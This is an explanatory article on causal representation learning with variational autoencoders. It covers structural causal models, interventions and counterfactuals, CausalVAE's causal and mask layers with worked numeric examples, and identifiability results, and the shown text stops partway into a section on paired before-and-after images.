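# Causal representation learning with variational autoencoders: interventions, counterfactual queries and failures

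## What is a causal latent factor, and what can one ask of it?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables that produced raw data, such as images, and the causal relations among those variables. Ordinary causal analysis starts with known variables, such as smoking and lung disease in an epidemiologist's dataset, whereas a camera records only pixels. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) called the step from low-level observations to high-level causal variables a central problem for AI and causality.

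Much of the work on this problem uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that encodes data as a distribution over a few latent variables and decodes samples from it back into data. A latent factor is one coordinate, or one block of coordinates, of that code. In an ordinary VAE, the factors are only a compact summary of the input. A causal latent factor tracks a real property of the scene, and the model contains an equation that computes it from the factors that cause it. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard example, using pictures of a pendulum with a light shining on it. The position of the light and the angle of the pendulum determine the position and length of the shadow. With causal factors for all four, a user could move the pendulum inside the model and get a picture in which the shadow has moved too.

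### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They assumed that a random process generates each data point $x$ by drawing a hidden vector $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then drawing $x$ from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ that depends on $z$. A neural network, the decoder, computes $p(x \mid z)$. Training should raise $p(x)$, the probability that the model gives to the data, but $p(x)$ is an integral over every possible $z$, and nobody can evaluate it exactly when it contains a neural network. The same problem prevents exact inference of which $z$ produced a given $x$.

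The remedy is a second network, the encoder. For each input it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every latent coordinate, and these define a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$ that approximates the true answer to the reverse question. Kingma and Welling then trained both networks on a quantity that never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

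KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$ is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, so a better encoder makes the bound tighter.

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input from a $z$ sampled from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, the term equals the expected squared error times $-1/(2\tau^2)$, plus a constant, as explained in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

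The second term penalizes the encoder for departing from the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. The penalty for one coordinate is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. A coordinate with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input has zero penalty and carries no information about the input. For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is about 0.82. Without this term, the encoder could shrink every $\sigma$ to zero, and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder, with codes scattered over the latent space and empty regions between them that decode to nonsense.

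Training also needs gradients, and a random draw has none. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing the sample as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn separately from a standard normal distribution. This $\epsilon$ is a training device, unrelated to the noise terms of a causal model.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term:

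$$z_i = f_i(\text{parents of } z_i,\ e_i)$$

The parents of $z_i$ are its direct causes. The noise term $e_i$, or exogenous noise, is the part of $z_i$ that the modelled causes do not determine. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, which is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) if no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, because a dependence between two of them would point to a common cause missing from the model.

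Three variables are enough to show everything this section needs:

$$z_1 = e_1, \qquad z_2 = 2z_1 + e_2, \qquad z_3 = 3z_2 + e_3$$

where each $e_i$ is an independent standard normal draw. The DAG is the chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. Every variable has mean 0, and the variances are 1, 5 and 46.

The equations are assignments, and their direction matters. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes directed graphical models, which write a joint distribution as a product of terms, one for each variable given its parents. That product alone does not make the arrows causal. With suitable coefficients and noise, the chain $z_3 \to z_2 \to z_1$ produces exactly the same joint distribution as the chain above, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. But the two chains give different results when someone forces $z_2$ to 5. In the original chain, the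 mean of $z_3$ rises to 15 and the mean of $z_1$ stays at 0. In the reversed chain, the mean of $z_3$ stays at 0 and the mean of $z_1$ rises to 2.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption in causal representation learning that an SCM generates the causal variables and an unknown function then mixes them into an observation, such as an image. The learner sees the observation and must recover variables, or at least groups of variables, that correspond to the causal ones.

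### Ways to intervene

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. The best-known kind is the hard intervention, written $do(z = c)$, which sets a variable to a constant and so removes the influence of its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes without necessarily removing their influence.

Usage varies beyond that. Schölkopf and colleagues treat "hard" and "perfect" as synonyms, and likewise "soft" and "imperfect". Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, draw finer lines: a perfect intervention removes the parents but may leave the variable random, and an imperfect one keeps all the original parents under a new equation. Applied to $z_2$ in the chain, the options look like this:

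| Intervention on $z_2$ | New equation for $z_2$ | Mean of $z_3$ | Variance of $z_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2z_1 + e_2$ | 0 | 46 |
| Hard | $5$ | 15 | 1 |
| Perfect, still random | $5 + e_2$ | 15 | 10 |
| Soft (imperfect) | $z_1 + e_2$ | 0 | 19 |

The soft intervention in the last row does not change the mean of $z_3$, so a test that compares only means would not detect it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

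Judea Pearl sorted questions about a causal system into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes them as seeing, doing and imagining. An observational question concerns what one variable reveals about another. An interventional question concerns what would happen across a population if someone set a variable from outside. A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened in one observed case had something been different, with that case's noise held fixed.

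If we observe $z_2 = 5$ in the chain, we learn something about $z_1$, because a high $z_2$ is probably due in part to a high $z_1$. The covariance of the two is 2 and the variance of $z_2$ is 5, so the expected $z_1$ is $(2/5) \times 5 = 2$. The rest of the observed value comes from $e_2$, whose expected value is now 1. If we instead set $z_2$ to 5, we learn nothing about $z_1$, and its expected value stays at 0, because setting $z_2$ overrides the equation that linked it to $z_1$.

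The expected $z_3$ is 15 either way. In this chain, nothing that influences $z_2$ also influences $z_3$ by another route, so seeing a value of $z_2$ and setting it lead to the same predictions about its effects and differ only in predictions about its causes. When there is another route, the predictions about effects can differ too. Bareinboim and colleagues give a made-up medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug kills every patient without resistance, so 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody, compared with 40% if nobody got it. Yet among patients who took the drug 74% survive, against 32% of the others.

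The counterfactual question in the same example is whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. Only about 2% of them would have, far below the 25% survival rate under universal treatment, because an untreated patient who died was very probably not resistant. No experiment can sample this quantity directly, since nobody can go back and treat those patients. Computing it requires the equations and the distribution of the noise.

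Bareinboim and colleagues also proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level without additional assumptions. For example, the two chains that run in opposite directions produce identical observations but contradictory results under intervention.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps, which Komanduri and colleagues list as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that in one case the noise was $e = (1, 0.5, -1)$. The equations then give $z = (1, 2.5, 6.5)$, and an observer sees $z but not $e$. The query is what $z$ would have been if $z_1$ had been 2.

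Abduction infers the noise terms of the observed case. Solving each equation for its noise term gives $e_1 = 1$, $e_2 = 2.5 - 2 \times 1 = 0.5$, and $e_3 = 6.5 - 3 \times 2.5 = -1$.

Action replaces the equation for $z_1$ with $z_1 = 2$ and touches nothing else.

The prediction step evaluates the altered equations in order, using the recovered noise. This gives $z_2 = 2 \times 2 + 0.5 = 4.5$ and $z_3 = 3 \times 4.5 - 1 = 12.5$, so the counterfactual is $(2, 4.5, 12.5)$.

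The interventional query with the same setting, $do(z_1 = 2)$, has a different answer because it uses fresh noise. This noise averages to zero, so the mean outcome is $(2, 4, 12)$. Individual outcomes scatter around that mean, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 for $z_3$, whereas the counterfactual for this fully observed case is a single point. Using the interventional mean to answer the counterfactual query would give an error of 0.5 in $z_2$, which is the value of $e_2$ that abduction would have recovered. The error in $z_3$ is also 0.5, but only because the effects of $e_2$ and $e_3$ partly offset each other ($3 \times 0.5 - 1$).

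Abduction rarely identifies the noise exactly. If the observer had seen only $z_3 = 6.5$, many combinations of noise would fit, and abduction would return a distribution over them. The counterfactual $z_3$ under $do(z_1 = 2)$ would then have a mean of about 13.4 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, only slightly smaller than with no observation. Schölkopf and colleagues describe interventional and counterfactual questions as the ends of a continuum from knowing nothing about the case's noise to knowing all of it. A VAE typically works between those ends because its encoder returns a distribution over codes rather than a single code.

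### Why independent latents do not pass on a change

Before causal versions appeared, most work on interpretable VAEs aimed at disentangled representations, in which each latent factor tracks one property of the data. The best-known method, *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey et al., 2017), multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a number β greater than 1, which makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Because the prior's coordinates are uncorrelated, the larger KL term pushes the latent factors towards statistical independence.

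This suits properties that vary independently. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a simulator that can draw a small green apple just as well as a small red one or a big green one. Their derivation allows properties that depend on each other to stay entangled in a separate part of the latent code.

All three variables in the chain depend on each other. The correlation is 0.89 between $z_1$ and $z_2$ and 0.99 between $z_2$ and $z_3$, so a code with one coordinate per variable fits the independent prior badly. Suppose a β-VAE learned such a code anyway. The usual way to inspect it is a traversal, which changes one latent factor, holds the others at their inferred values and decodes the result. If we start from $(1, 2.5, 6.5)$ and move the first factor to 2, the decoder receives $(2, 2.5, 6.5)$, but the correct counterfactual is $(2, 4.5, 12.5)$. In the pendulum pictures, the pendulum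 would swing but the shadow would stay where it was. Changing the first factor doesn't change the second because no part of the network computes the second from the first. Schölkopf and colleagues describe independent factors as the special case of an SCM whose graph has no arrows.

One way round this is to make the code out of the noise terms $e_1, e_2, e_3$, which are independent and standard normal and so would match the prior perfectly. The decoder would then have to contain the whole chain of equations, and raising $e_1$ from 1 to 2 would produce the right picture, with all three variables changed. But such a code has no coordinate for $z_2$. To set $z_2$ to 5, the user would have to set $e_2 = 5 - 2e_1$, which requires knowing the equation now hidden in the decoder. The training objective also does not favour the true noise terms over a rotated mixture of them, so the user could not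 count on finding $e_1$ in any single coordinate.

Schölkopf and colleagues outlined a design with explicit structural equations. An encoder infers the noise, a causal layer of structural equations turns the noise into causal factors, and a decoder turns the factors into an image. The causal layer computes the factors from one another along a graph, which the designer may supply or the network may learn. CausalVAE follows this design. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) judges causal methods better suited than methods that assume independent factors to data whose factors may influence each other, but warns that the graph may be hard to specify correctly in practice.

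### World models

So far the latent factors have described a single picture. A world model adds time and action. It encodes an observation, predicts the next latent state given an action, and can feed each prediction back in to predict several steps ahead. Its backbone consists of the encoder and the transition network, which makes the predictions. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, insert a causal layer between the two. They argue that when a world model is trained only for prediction, its latent state doesn't explicitly represent which variables cause which, so the model may forecast ordinary sequences well but predict poorly when someone intervenes on the state, for example by moving one of several bodies that attract each other by gravity.

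## How does a causal layer inside a VAE carry out an intervention?

CausalVAE carries out an intervention by overwriting one latent factor and then recomputing the factors that depend on it. Yang and colleagues presented the model at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021 and believed it was the first working implementation of causal disentanglement. A single round of recomputation with its equations captures the changed factor's direct effects but not its indirect ones, which matters for everything built on those equations.

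### From picture to factors and back

An input passes through four components. The first is the encoder, which takes an image $x$ together with a vector of labels $u$ and returns a distribution over the noise terms $e$. There is one label for each concept of interest, such as the angle of the pendulum. A linear causal layer then turns the noise into causal factors:

$$z = A^T z + e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = (I - A^T)^{-1} e$$

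Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a matrix of learned weights, where $A_{ji}$ is the strength of the arrow from $z_j$ to $z_i$. Yang and colleagues wrote that nonlinear equations would generally be preferable, but that they chose linear ones for simplicity. Komanduri and colleagues think the linear assumption is often unrealistic.

In the three-variable chain of the previous section, $A_{12} = 2$, $A_{23} = 3$ and every other entry is zero. This gives

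$$(I - A^T)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 6 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row gives $z_3 = 6e_1 + 3e_2 + e_3$. The 6 is the product of the weights on the two arrows from $z_1$ to $z_3$. Inverting the matrix adds up the influence along every path, however long. For the noise $(1, 0.5, -1)$, the result is $(1, 2.5, 6.5)$, as before.

The third component, the mask layer, computes every factor a second time, now from its parents:

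$$z_i^{\text{out}} = g_i(A_i \circ z^{\text{in}}) + e_i$$

$A_i$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, and $\circ$ is entrywise multiplication, so any factor without an arrow into $z_i$ is set to zero. Yang and colleagues added the mildly nonlinear function $g_i$ because it made the results more stable. If $g_i$ sums its inputs, as in the worked examples below, the mask layer returns an unaltered $z$ unchanged and is therefore redundant for plain reconstruction. Its purpose is to let the user change a factor and have its children change in response.

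Finally, the decoder generates an image from the mask layer's output. In practice, each factor is a block of numbers. In the *Supplementary Material of CausalVAE*, Yang, Liu and colleagues report blocks of 4 numbers for synthetic images and 32 for faces.

### Fitting the factors to the labels

The training objective starts from an ELBO with two KL terms where an ordinary VAE has one:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}(q(e \mid x, u) \,\|\, N(0, I)) - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x, u) \,\|\, p(z \mid u))$$

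The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second keeps the noise terms close to independent standard normal draws. The third ties each factor to its own label. In the basic version, the prior $p(z_i \mid u_i)$ is a normal distribution with mean $u_i$ and variance 1, so a factor whose mean lies two units from its label adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ to the penalty. Without this term, the coordinate meant for the shadow's length could represent some mixture of the shadow and the light. Yang and colleagues' identifiability theorem also depends on this term.

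CausalVAE needs a label for every concept on every training image. Yang and colleagues call this "weak supervision" because the user does not have to supply the causal graph. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020), which proposes a competing model, classes CausalVAE as fully supervised because its prior needs the true factors. "Fully supervised" seems to better describe what a user has to collect.

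The label prior also works against the causal layer to some extent, because it treats the factors as independent given the labels, whereas the layer spreads each noise term over all its descendants. If the encoder gives every noise term the variance $s^2$, the three factors in the chain have variances $s^2$, $5s^2$ and $46s^2$, which sum to $52s^2$. Without arrows, the sum would be $3s^2$. The third term of the ELBO is larger by half the difference, which penalizes strong arrows. The abstract of *SCM-VAE*, a later design, makes the similar but more general point that an independent prior of this kind can make causal dependencies harder to learn.

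### Learning the graph

Two further terms fit the matrix $A$. One predicts each label from the labels of its parents, and the other does the same for the latent factors:

$$l_u = \mathbb{E}\,\|u - \sigma(A^T u)\|^2, \qquad l_m = \mathbb{E} \sum_i \|z_i - g_i(A_i \circ z)\|^2$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, which suits binary labels. The label term gives $A$ a target that does not depend on the images. The latent term makes $A$ and the functions $g_i$ describe the factors that the encoder finds.

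Yang and colleagues require both quantities to stay below small constants. This is odd for $l_m$, because its formula leaves out the noise $e_i$, so even the true equations do not bring it to zero. In the chain, the correct $A$ gives $l_m = 3$, the sum of the three noise variances. Minimizing the term as written fits the arrows, but it also pushes the encoder toward factors with little noise of their own.

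If $A$ could be any matrix, the identity would predict every label perfectly from itself (leaving $\sigma$ aside). The acyclicity penalty excludes that solution along with every longer loop:

$$H(A) = \text{tr}\left[\left(I + \tfrac{c}{m} A \circ A\right)^n\right] - n$$

Here $n$ is the number of factors, $c/m$ is a positive constant, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Squaring the entries of $A$ makes every weight positive or zero, so two loops can't cancel. Each diagonal entry of a power of the resulting matrix adds up the weights of the routes that start and end at the same variable. A graph without loops has no such routes, so only the identity contributes to the trace. The trace then equals $n$, and the penalty is zero.

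Suppose we add an arrow of strength $w$ from $z_3$ back to $z_1$ in the chain. With $c/m = 1$, the penalty is $3 \times 2^2 \times 3^2 \times w^2 = 108w^2$. The penalty is 1.08 at $w = 0.1$ and falls smoothly to zero as the arrow shrinks, so gradient descent can remove the loop. Trying graphs one at a time would mean checking 543 DAGs for four variables and more than $10^{18}$ for ten. Yang and colleagues took the idea of a differentiable constraint from NOTEARS, a 2018 method for finding causal graphs. *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) surveys the many methods that use continuous optimization in this way.

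The penalty is zero for both the chain and the reversed chain, so it can't determine the direction of the arrows. That leaves the fit to determine direction, and a least-squares fit can depend on the units of the labels. If the labels are the chain's three variables, the best linear fit leaves a total squared error of 3 with the arrows in the true direction and about 46.3 with all of them reversed. But if every label is first rescaled to variance 1, both directions leave an error of 1.22. The original fit favoured the true direction only because the variances grew along the chain. A fork in which the middle variable causes the other two is another possible graph, since Vowels and colleagues explain that it implies the same conditional independence as either chain.

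The complete loss is $-\text{ELBO} + \alpha H + \beta l_u + \gamma l_m$. In the supplement, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and the other two weights to 1. They found it hard to learn $z$ and $A$ together, so they first trained $A$ alone on the labels, with the rest of the network frozen and the logistic function removed. During this stage, they raised the weight on the squared penalty tenfold whenever $H$ stayed above a quarter of its previous value. The initial graph therefore comes from ordinary causal discovery on a table of labels, without using the images.

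### Entering the intervention

To set a factor, the user writes the new value into the mask layer twice, at the input and at the output. The input copy carries the change to the factor's children. The output copy is needed because the layer would otherwise recompute the factor from its parents and noise, which would undo the intervention. In the chain, $z_1$ would return to $e_1 = 1$.

Take the case from the previous section, with $z = (1, 2.5, 6.5)$ and noise $(1, 0.5, -1)$, and ask what would have happened if $z_1$ had been 2. The input to the mask layer becomes $(2, 2.5, 6.5)$. The layer holds $z_1$ at 2 and computes

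$$z_2 = 2 \times 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, \qquad z_3 = 3 \times 2.5 - 1 = 6.5$$

The value of $z_2$ is right, but $z_3$ should be 12.5. The layer computes all its outputs at the same time from the input values, and the input value of $z_2$ was still the old one. A second pass, with the first output as its input, fixes this:

| Stage | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed case | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
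| After one pass | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| After two passes | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Correct counterfactual | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

After $k$ passes, every factor whose longest path from the changed factor has at most $k$ arrows has the right value. This rule follows from the mask equation, not from measurements of a trained model. One pass is enough for $do(z_2 = 5)$ in the chain, where it gives $z_3 = 3 \times 5 - 1 = 14$. One pass is also enough for the pendulum pictures, because the light and the pendulum act on the shadow directly.

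When one pass is too few, the update is incomplete and, more seriously, the resulting combination of factors can be very unlikely. The values $z_2 = 4.5$ and $z_3 = 6.5$ satisfy the third equation only if $e_3 = -7$, which is seven standard deviations below its mean. The decoder would have to generate an output from a combination of factors with almost no examples in the training data.

Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a repeated pass through the mask layer. Yang and colleagues' diagram shows one row of factors before the mask layer and one after it, and their instructions go from fixing the chosen factor to decoding the result. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar sequence, in which the encoder finds the noise, the linear equation gives $z$, and $z$ goes into the next equation.

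One of their results is only weak evidence against this reading. Their synthetic dataset Flow shows a cup of water with a ball in it and a hole in its side. The ball's size affects the water's height, which, together with the hole's position, determines how the water flows out. In the supplement, Yang and colleagues report that intervening on the ball's size changed both the height and the flow, although the flow is a grandchild of the ball's size in their graph. Repeated passes would explain the change in flow, but so would a direct arrow from ball size to flow in the learned $A$, or a decoder that draws the flow partly from the factor for the water's height. They also saw both changes in ConditionVAE, a VAE with the same labels but no causal layer.

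In a linear model, one can solve the whole system again instead of making repeated passes. *Causal Adversarial Network for Learning Conditional and Interventional Distributions* (2020) does this by removing every arrow into the chosen variable, replacing that variable's noise with the chosen value, and inverting the matrix. In the chain, this changes the noise from $(1, 0.5, -1)$ to $(2, 0.5, -1)$ and gives $(2, 4.5, 12.5)$. One can also evaluate the equations in causal order, parents before children, which works for nonlinear equations too. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) propagates a change through all descendants before decoding an image.

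*VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) proved a closely related result for another kind of VAE. The model works on observed variables with a known graph and uses graph neural networks, in which each layer passes information one arrow further. Its decoder can capture interventions only if the number of hidden layers is at least one less than the length of the longest path. The longest path in the three-variable chain has two arrows, so the decoder needs one hidden layer plus its output layer. These give two rounds of message passing, matching the two passes in the table. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation for graphs with long paths, since graph neural networks tend to perform worse as they get deeper.

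### The experiments of 2021

Yang and colleagues tested CausalVAE on Pendulum, Flow and two groups of attributes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. A simulator produced the roughly 7,000 Pendulum images by drawing the two angles independently and calculating the shadow from them with trigonometry, so nothing else affects the shadow. In Flow, which has about 8,000 images, the water's height also depends on the original water level, which varies from image to image and has no label, so it acts as exogenous noise. The simulator also adds a little noise to gravity.

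For a numerical comparison they used the Maximal Information Coefficient (MIC) and the Total Information Coefficient (TIC). Both measure how strongly two variables depend on each other, including when the relation is curved. Here the two variables are a learned factor and the label for the same concept. The table gives MIC and then TIC, in percent, with the standard errors for MIC:

| Dataset | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | β-VAE |
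| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4; 81.6 | 93.8 ± 3.3; 80.5 | 22.6 ± 4.6; 12.5 |
| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3; 56.4 | 75.5 ± 2.3; 56.5 | 23.6 ± 3.2; 12.5 |
| CelebA, smile group | 83.7 ± 6.2; 71.6 | 78.8 ± 10.9; 66.1 | 22.5 ± 1.2; 9.9 |
| CelebA, beard group | 92.3 ± 5.6; 83.3 | 89.8 ± 6.2; 78.7 | 22.4 ± 1.9; 9.8 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that CausalVAE aligns best with the labels of all the methods, but ConditionVAE beat it on Flow. If the runs were independent, the two models never differ by more than about 1.3 standard errors. Models that had labels did much better than models without them. A version of CausalVAE without the label prior and the mask layer scored between 11 and 27 on MIC, about as badly as β-VAE. Since ConditionVAE does well with labels and no causal layer, the labels probably account for nearly all of the alignment.

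High scores are also weak evidence that a model handles interventions correctly. MIC and TIC compare factors with labels before any intervention, so a model could score well even if every arrow in $A$ were reversed. Some of the agreement may also come from copying, because CausalVAE's encoder receives the labels as input.

The evidence on interventions is mostly pictures. For Pendulum, Yang and colleagues set one factor at a time to 0 in a series of images. When they fixed the pendulum's angle, it came out almost the same in every image, and they judged that the shadow had moved as physics requires. In ConditionVAE, changing an effect's factor sometimes left the whole image unchanged. On faces, changing the smile factor also changed the mouth, but changing the mouth factor did not change the smile. In the supplement, Yang and colleagues compare these pictures with those of CausalGAN, an earlier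 image generator that needs the causal graph in advance, and report that changing the beard in CausalGAN also changed the person's gender.

These pictures suggest that the causal layer has an effect, but they don't provide an error rate. One could have been calculated for Pendulum, because the simulator can compute the correct shadow for any pair of angles.

### What is the true graph of a face?

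For Pendulum and Flow, "ground truth" means the program that generated the images. CelebA has no such program, and nobody intervened on the people in the photographs. Yang and colleagues still plot the learned matrix beside one they call the true matrix, and report that the learned matrix quickly converges to it. The true matrix can only be their own judgement about which attributes cause which. They are fairly open about this elsewhere in the paper, where they ask whether interventions agree with "our understanding of the causal system".

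Some of the arrows are hard to interpret even as judgements. A smile is partly a position of the mouth, so it is unclear what it would mean to set the smile and let the mouth respond. Changing the gender factor also changed the eyes in the generated faces. This might reflect makeup, posing or the choice of photographs, each of which would imply a different causal graph.

The labels of two attributes don't determine the direction of an arrow between them either. CelebA's labels are $-1$ or $1$. Let $r$ be the average product of the smile label and the mouth label. The best linear prediction of either label from the other has a mean squared error of $1 - r^2$, and the label without a parent contributes 1, so the pretraining loss is $2 - r^2$ whichever way the arrow points. Other attributes can help reveal the direction. Vowels and colleagues explain that when two unconnected variables cause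 a third, they leave a pattern in the data that reveals the direction of both arrows. But that inference assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the attributes, which they call a strong and often inappropriate assumption.

*Causal Representation Learning via Counterfactual Intervention* discusses the arrow from age to baldness in the beard group. Baldness also depends on genes, habits and jobs, none of which appear in the image. Bald people are also much rarer in the data than people with hair, which weakens the effect a model learns. A dataset of celebrities may distort the relation further, because age and appearance affect who becomes famous.

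If intervening on the smile also opens the mouth, but intervening on the mouth leaves the smile unchanged, then the network is following the arrow in $A$. If that arrow were reversed, the effect would run the other way, and CelebA contains no experiment that could show which direction is correct.

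## When do the learned factors match the real causes?

Learned factors match the real causes only when the training data contain something beyond single images, such as labels, before-and-after pairs or the results of experiments. For one pair of labelled attributes, the face photographs were not enough to determine which attribute causes the other. Without labels, the images do not determine the attributes either.

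### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the best-known version of this result. The simplest case is a VAE with two latent factors and a standard normal prior. Suppose that $z_1$ is the pendulum's angle, $z_2$ is the position of the light, and the decoder draws the right picture for every pair. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

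$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotated coordinates are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then apply the first decoder, so both models generate pictures with the same distribution $p(x)$, and no amount of data can distinguish them. But in the second model, moving one coordinate changes both the pendulum and the light.

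The ELBO may still be higher for one rotation than for others, because a standard encoder models the uncertainty in each coordinate independently and can't represent every rotated posterior. However, that rotation isn't guaranteed to be the true one.

The theorem covers any prior with a density and at least two independent coordinates. For each such prior, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. For example, if the coordinates are uniform, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the resulting vector, and convert each coordinate back to uniform.

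Replacing the independent prior with a causal one does not help. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that the problem affects every prior that does not depend on an additional observed variable. In the three-variable chain, for example, a code made of the noise terms has no arrows between its coordinates but can produce the same images.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some runs scored well, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset and metric matched or beat randomly chosen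 settings on a different dataset and metric only 54.9% of the time.

They did not conclude that the task is hopeless, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method must assume that structure, and the assumption must be true. Identifiability theorems state such assumptions and what follows from them. In the strongest usual form, which Li and colleagues call component-wise identifiability, each learned factor is an invertible function of exactly one true factor, and only the order is unknown. The weaker block-level form, which Li and colleagues consider often more realistic, recovers groups of factors that may still be mixed within each group.

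### Labels and other side information

Khemakhem and colleagues gave the first rigorous identifiability proof for a VAE. Their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), uses an extra observed variable $u$, such as a class label, a time index or the previous data point. The proof requires that the factors be independent of one another given $u$ and that their distributions change with $u$.

An example with two classes of images shows why this can rule out the rotation. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variances 1 and 4 in the first class, and 4 and 1 in the second. After the 45-degree rotation, the coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 in the first class and $-1.5$ in the second. iVAE's prior allows no correlation within a class, so the rotated code does not fit the prior.

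But if the two classes differ only in their means and every variance is 1, the rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated in both classes, so the model can learn rotated means. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that Gaussian factors remain mixed in this case, however many classes there are.

The general theorem also requires a decoder that never maps two codes to the same noiseless image, and $nk + 1$ sufficiently different values of $u$, where $n$ is the number of factors and $k$ is the number of varying parameters per factor. Three factors with changing means and variances therefore need seven values. Under some further smoothness conditions, the theorem guarantees that the learned factors match the true ones, except that their order may differ and each may be transformed separately. An earlier version of the paper extended this result to discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues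 withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

Independence given $u$ is a hard requirement for causal factors to meet, because they can affect one another. Suppose $u$ changes only the noise variances in the chain. Within each class, $z_2$ still depends on $z_1$, while the noise terms $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are independent. An iVAE would recover these noise terms and leave the causal equations in the decoder.

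CausalVAE adapts iVAE's argument to data with a label for every concept. The theorem of Yang and colleagues makes four assumptions:

- The noise added to the decoder's output has a characteristic function (its Fourier transform) that is almost never zero, so the noise does not erase information about the noiseless image.
- The decoder is differentiable and its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, has full rank, so a small change in the factors always changes the image.
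- The statistics that describe each factor's distribution are almost never zero.
- The labels are not zero.

The conclusion is that each learned factor matches the true factor for the same label, up to scale and shift.

The result about Gaussian factors doesn't apply to CausalVAE, even though its basic prior has a fixed variance and only the mean changes with the label. That result is for iVAE, which learns the means, whereas CausalVAE fixes the mean of coordinate $i$ at label $i$. A rotated code would need means that mix two labels, which CausalVAE doesn't allow. So the factors line up with the labels because the designer assigned each label to a coordinate. CausalVAE's theorem also assumes that the true factors follow this prior, in which they are independent given the labels.

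Yang and colleagues state in their appendix that the learned noise is a linear function of the true noise and that the graph's adjacency matrix $A$ is identifiable "up to a linear equivalent class". Taken literally, that class includes the empty graph, so this result gives little information about the graph. With $A = 0$, the learned noise would equal the latent factors $z$, which are an invertible linear function of the true noise. Yang and colleagues attribute strict identifiability to the nonlinear mask layer and the labels, but give no separate proof.

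### Pairs of images before and after a change

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) uses pairs of images instead of the labels. Each pair shows the same system before and after an unknown intervention on at most one factor. The intervened factor gets a new random value, and the noise terms of the other factors stay the same.

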